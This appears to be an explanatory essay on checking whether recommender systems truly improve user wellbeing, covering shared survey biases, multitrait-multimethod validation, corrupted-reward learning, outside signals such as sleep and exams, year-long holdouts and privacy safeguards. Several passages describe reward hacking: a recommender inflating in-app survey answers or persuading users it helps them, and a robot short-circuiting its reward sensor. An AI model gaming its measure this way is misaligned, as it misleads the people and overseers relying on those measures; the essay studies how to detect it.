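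Suppose the recommender learns to raise everyone's answer in the app by 0.3 without improving anyone's wellbeing, perhaps by placing the question after a funny clip. The correlation stays at 0.5, because adding the same amount to every answer doesn't change the differences between them. A company that relied on this correlation to validate its survey would not detect that the answers were inflated.

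The averages do show the problem. Compared with a holdout group, answers in the app have risen by 0.3 and postal answers have not changed. Because V cancels out of the difference X₁ − X₂, about 350 people in each group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

The check fails if the errors share a cause. Suppose the feed persuades people that the app is good for them, and this belief, S, colours whatever they say about their lives:

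X₁ = V + S + e₁

X₂ = V + S + e₂

If S also varies between people with a variance of 1, the correlation between the surveys is 2/3, or about 0.67. They agree better than before, although each is now a worse measure of wellbeing. The average answers could change in any of these ways:

| What the feed does | True wellbeing | Answer in the app | Answer by post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes people better off | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
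| Raises only the answer in the app | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Persuades people that the app is good for them | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The surveys give the same results whether the feed has helped people or only persuaded them that it has. Surveying more people would not distinguish the two cases, but a signal unaffected by S might.

### Agreement between different methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) define reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring something, and validity as agreement between very different ways. They treat the independence of methods as a matter of degree. For example, a postal survey is more independent of an app's own survey than a second question in the app would be, but less independent than wristband measurements.

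Campbell and Fiske (1959) propose measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. If classmates can judge honesty, their ratings of a child's honesty should correlate more strongly with a separate test of honesty than with their ratings of the child's poise. Data on schoolchildren from 1934 showed the opposite. Classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but the ratings of each quality correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of that quality. The classmates may mostly have been recording whether they liked the child.

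A recording device can also make different traits look more closely related than they are. In a 1937 study of laboratory animals, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the researcher measured both with an activity wheel. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured by a different apparatus. An animal that runs a lot on the wheel will seem both hungry and thirsty. Similarly, a platform that infers interest, connection and satisfaction from activity in its usage logs will give its heaviest users high scores on all three.

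In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the original method does not separate real disagreement from random error and has no formal significance tests. They use several questions per trait to remove the random error, then test the remaining correlations.

However, removing random error does not remove a shared bias. If the survey answers have only separate errors, V makes up half the variance of each answer, so the corrected correlation is 0.5/0.5 = 1. If the answers also share a belief, S, then V and S together make up two thirds of the variance, and the corrected correlation is still 0.67/0.67 = 1.

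Marsh and colleagues also advise against treating every difference between methods as error. For example, a parent and a teenager may disagree about how the teenager is doing because they see different parts of the teenager's life.

### Learning from a corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies the same difficulty in systems that learn from rewards. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot can observe the reward for standing in the shower only while it is there, so nothing contradicts the false reading.

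Everitt and colleagues prove that if there are no limits on how the observed reward can be corrupted, no strategy can guarantee a good result. Suppose users rate one feed 0.9 and another 0.2. The ratings may be accurate, or they may reverse the truth, so that the feeds are really worth 0.1 and 0.8. Both possibilities produce the same data, and whichever feed the system chooses, its true values under the two possibilities add up to 1, so a high value under one means a low value under the other. They also show that a system designed to seek the true reward, and to treat the observed one only as evidence, can still do almost as badly as possible even when only a few situations give false readings.

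What helps is information about a situation from outside it. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues prove that a system can learn the true rewards if it can observe each situation in one of two ways:

- from a place that is known to give correct readings, or
- from more than 2q places, when at most q places give false ones.

The second condition works by majority vote. If at most one source is wrong, three sources are enough. If there are only two and they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

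The theorem assumes that all correct sources agree exactly, but data from surveys and wristbands never do. It also limits how many sources can be wrong. If ten surveys all reflect the same persuasion, they count as ten wrong sources and would outvote the correct ones.

People's judgments of a feed may be most reliable after time away from it. They could judge it after a week without using it, when the last clip they saw can no longer affect their answers. But if the system has changed what they want, as in user tampering, the change may last longer than a week.

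For systems without outside information, Everitt and colleagues also suggest a precaution that limits the damage from false readings but does not detect them. The system picks at random from all the options whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of always choosing the highest. If at most 0.1% of options give false readings and good options are plentiful, the average loss is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

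### What makes an outside signal useful

A signal can be completely independent of the recommender and still say little about wellbeing. If a signal has a correlation r with true wellbeing, and the feed affects it only through wellbeing, an improvement of d SD in wellbeing moves the signal by r × d SD. A simple comparison of two groups then needs about

n ≈ 15.7 / (r × d)²

people in each. For an improvement of 0.05 SD, that is about 6,300 people with a perfect signal, 25,000 if r is 0.5, and 630,000 if r is 0.1. A small study that finds no change in a weakly related signal is therefore not evidence that a reported gain in wellbeing is false.

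The main candidates have different weaknesses.

| Signal | Could it share the app survey's errors? | Usual wait | Main practical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep recorded by a wristband | Hardly | One night | Continuous health data |
| School exams | Hardly, if students sit them without AI | Months | Linking children's records to their viewing |
| Later survey | Yes, if persuasion lasts | Weeks or months | People stop answering |
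| Report by a friend or relative | Yes, if they rely on what the user tells them | Weeks | Two people have to agree to take part |
| Independent panel | Yes, if persuasion lasts | Months | Few members in any test group |

Different ways of measuring sleep give very different averages. *Understanding sleep and smartphone use in diverse adolescents through passive digital monitoring* cites a study in which teenagers reported sleeping about 8.25 hours a night, while wrist monitors recorded about 6.9. Its own participants averaged 8.7 hours by digital monitoring. A constant error would cancel out in a comparison of randomly chosen groups, so even a biased wrist monitor could show whether a new feed reduces sleep.

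Sleep inferred from phone use is less suitable for judging a feed. If software treats the last use of the phone as the start of sleep, someone who puts the phone down and reads a book for an hour will appear to be asleep. A feed that reduced late-night phone use would then seem to lengthen sleep even if it didn't.

Diaries are cheap, but *Comparison of Sleep Features Across Smartphone Sensors, Actigraphy, and Diaries* reports that response rates are often low when people must report every morning. Laboratory recordings usually take at least two nights and may not reflect how people sleep at home. Wristbands are a practical compromise. *Using a Consumer Wearable Activity Monitoring Device to Study Physical Activity* reports that participants aged about 17 were likely to agree to wear a Fitbit and to keep it on for the requested time. However, they already belonged to a long-term health study,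 and ordinary users might be less willing to share such data with a video app.

A school exam score doesn't depend on what a student thinks of an app, so it should be a good check on a feed or assistant that is supposed to help people learn, as it was in the Turkish chatbot trial. It is a poor check on wellbeing, since an anxious student may do very well. Coursework is less independent than an exam, because the assistant under test may have written some of it. If a company assigned whole schools to different versions of its product, each school could report only its average score, and nobody would need to link a child's grades to their viewing history.

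Surveying people later removes the effect of a passing mood on their answers, but not the effect of a lasting belief. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge planned to survey people outside the feed at the start, after two months and after four months. It also planned to put short questions inside the feed for only half the people in each group. Comparing the halves would show whether the extra questions had led people to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

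Giving people more information before they answer may also help. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) suggests showing users a summary of their past month's recommendations and use, and asking how well it matches their goals. Someone who sees that they spent forty hours on clips can weigh that against their general impression that the app is good for them.

**Friends and relatives.** A friend may notice that someone has become withdrawn, or has started listening to people they used to dismiss. Such reports could be especially useful for measuring empathy, because people have an obvious reason to rate their own generously. But agreement between observers can be poor. Campbell and Fiske describe a study in which military officers and their subordinates both rated the officers' leadership on 11 qualities. The two groups' ratings of the same quality matched better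 than ratings of different qualities in only one case, and even there the correlation was only 0.29. Friends may also use the same feed, which could have persuaded them too.

**Independent panels.** The University of Southern California's Neely Center runs a regular survey of people's experiences on social media, and the six-month ranking experiment used some of its questions. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that outside groups started such projects because platforms did not publish their own results. Meta had surveyed minors about harassment and other bad experiences, but the findings became public only through a lawsuit.

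With an outside panel, the platform cannot choose the questions, drop inconvenient answers or decide who takes part. But comparing answers across platforms does not show what effect their feeds have. In a 2024 Harris poll, almost half of Generation Z respondents reportedly regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, and far fewer regretted YouTube or Netflix. The feeds may explain the difference, but so may who uses each service and what they use it for.

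A platform could solve this by telling the panel's organisers which members belong to its holdout group. But if the holdout contains 1% of users, a panel of 10,000 users will include about 100 people from it. The comparison could then reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 SD or more, several times the improvement in mood from leaving Facebook for six weeks. To detect smaller effects, the panel would have to recruit extra people from the holdout group.

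### Studies that combine phone use with other records

Some researchers already compare phone use with outside records, without a platform's help. *Sleep and smartphone use* (Decorte, Poels and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 days of iPhone and Apple Watch data donated by 68 people. Surveys often mix up whether heavy phone users sleep less than light users with whether the same person sleeps less after using the phone more. This design can separate the two questions. Decorte and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on phones and sleep as limited and inconsistent.

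The sample covers at most 952 nights. Even if every night counted as a separate observation, a study of that size could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.09 or more. Comparing one person's nights with each other also doesn't establish cause and effect, since someone who cannot sleep may pick up the phone.

In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), participants rated how much they regretted individual social media sessions and how meaningful those sessions were. Each evening, they also rated their sleep, stress and social contact. The study uses wearable and phone data to predict which sessions people will regret. These predictions could support a well-timed warning, but using wearable data does not make them an independent check on the ratings, because a model trained to reproduce survey answers also learns any bias in them.

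*Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (2025) takes a more intrusive approach, analysing 405,448 videos of the faces of 233 consenting adults over seven days. Each phone's front camera recorded automatically in the background after the participant unlocked the screen. Smiling does not depend on how anyone interprets a questionnaire, but it would be a risky way to judge a feed. A feed could produce more smiles by showing more jokes, and collecting the data would require filming people many times a day.

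### Keeping some evidence out of training

A company that finds a good outside signal will be tempted to add it to the value function. That may improve the recommendations, but the company can then no longer use the signal as an independent check.

In a variation on the earlier example of two surveys with separate errors, X₁ and X₂ score possible recommendations instead of people. The company can select recommendations by the app's score alone or by the average of the app's score and the outside score. The table shows what happens on average when the chosen score is 4.

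| What the company selects on | App's score | Outside score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| App's score only | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of both | 4 | 4 | 2.67 |

If the company selects on the app's score alone, the outside score correctly shows that the selected recommendations are worth 2. If it selects on both, it finds better recommendations, worth 2.67, but both scores now give the same figure, which is much too high. To discover this, the company would need a new signal that it had not used in the selection.

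Keeping a signal out of the ranking formula doesn't fully protect it from distortion if the team still uses it to choose releases. Suppose a team tests 20 changes that have no effect on wellbeing, with 6,300 survey answers per group, and releases whichever looks best. By chance, the winner will appear to improve wellbeing by about 0.03 SD. The team can correct for this by testing the winner again on new people. But if it uses the same survey to choose releases for years, it will also tend to favour changes that improve the answers without improving wellbeing, and retesting with that survey will not reveal the problem.

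A company could train its recommender on one set of indicators and reserve another for occasional evaluation. The people who choose the ranking weights should not see the reserved results often enough to tune the system to them. If the company later decides to train on a reserved indicator, it needs to find a replacement first.

### Measures chosen by a community

Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, proposes a process for building outside measures of wellbeing into a company's decisions.

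1. Identify the people the system affects, including those who do not use it, and involve them.
2. Choose a measure of wellbeing that matters to them.
3. Use it to judge the team that runs the system, to guide the algorithm, or both.
4. Evaluate the results, and change the measure when conditions change or people start to game it.

Stray distinguishes community wellbeing from the sum of individuals' happiness. One framework, the OECD's Better Life Index, includes life satisfaction, voter turnout, air pollution, and whether people feel safe walking alone at night. Most of these would be hard for a recommender to inflate, but they also change for many reasons unrelated to a feed. To link a change in voter turnout to a ranking formula, a company would have to compare whole towns whose feeds were ranked by different formulas.

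Established measures are often too expensive to collect at scale. Stray gives this as one reason Facebook used meaningful social interactions instead. The company told investors that it surveyed a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen, on Facebook or elsewhere. It also estimated that related changes to video had cut time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. YouTube made similar use of satisfaction surveys. Stray's main criticism is that neither company reported consulting users about the goal or published an evaluation of how the changes affected users.

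Outside measures also need interpretation. Stray warns that a fall in measured polarisation may only mean that minority voices have gone quiet. If a company trains on its chosen measure in the third step, it needs a different measure for the fourth.

Some people object to managing people's inner lives by numbers. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* accepts that this is troubling, but argues that refusing to measure the effects of large systems would not make them safer. This argument supports measuring wellbeing more strongly than optimising it, because a company can find out whether its feed harms people without training the feed to change how they feel.

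### Year-long holdout tests

*Better Feeds* proposes that the law require platforms to measure long-term effects. Each year, a platform would freeze the design of its service for a randomly chosen group of users for at least 12 months and compare them with everyone else. The comparison would cover how many people still used the service daily after one, six and twelve months, what users said about their experiences, and measures of harms and benefits such as wellbeing. The platform would publish the overall results, and an independent auditor would check them.

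The auditor is necessary because a platform could make its new design look better by neglecting the old one. If engineers stop retraining the models that serve the holdout group, its recommendations will gradually become less relevant. The main group will then seem to have benefited from the year's changes even if those changes had no effect. Moehring and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine both versions of the recommender and the make-up of both groups. They also want platforms to include extra people at higher risk, such as minors and the 1% who use the platform most, because an average could hide their problems.

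The test compares this year's service with last year's, so it will find no difference if both harm people equally. The proposal also lets platforms give both groups any change meant only to prevent immediate harm, such as one that reduces suicidal thoughts. This is humane, but the test then cannot measure the effect of those changes. Wellbeing surveys of the two groups could still share a bias if the feed has persuaded the main group that the app is good for them. A holdout therefore works best with at least one signal that does not depend on users' opinions.

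The rules described in *Better Feeds*, which covers the law up to March 2025, require much less. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to describe how their recommenders work and to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. Moehring and colleagues found that the resulting disclosures omitted the measures companies use to judge those recommenders. Regulators in the UK and Australia regularly survey people about their experiences online, which requires no data from the platforms. In the US, legislators in 35 states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and many of those were then challenged in court.

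The European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta in 2026 went further and criticised particular designs, such as the time tools. A regulator can check such complaints against usage logs without establishing whether anyone's wellbeing has changed.

### Cost and surveillance

The cost of outside evidence depends mainly on how often a company collects it. At an assumed $5 per completed survey, 12,600 answers would cost $63,000. A large platform could easily afford that once a year, but repeating it for each of 10,000 experiments would cost $630 million. Long holdouts also require the platform to maintain an old version of its service, and it may have to keep a change that loses users at first while it waits to see whether they come back.

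The harder objection is surveillance, because to check one number about wellbeing, a company might collect sleep records, grades and friends' opinions that it could later use for advertising or ranking. One safeguard is to have an outside body collect the surveys or sleep records. The platform would tell that body which group each volunteer belongs to and receive only the average for each group. It could then see whether a new feed had reduced people's sleep without learning who had slept badly.

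This separation would also help keep the evidence independent, because a recommender cannot learn to predict individual answers it never receives. The outside body would have to withhold results for very small groups, where an average can reveal what one person said. The body would still depend on volunteers, and the people who distrust the platform most may be the least likely to sign up.
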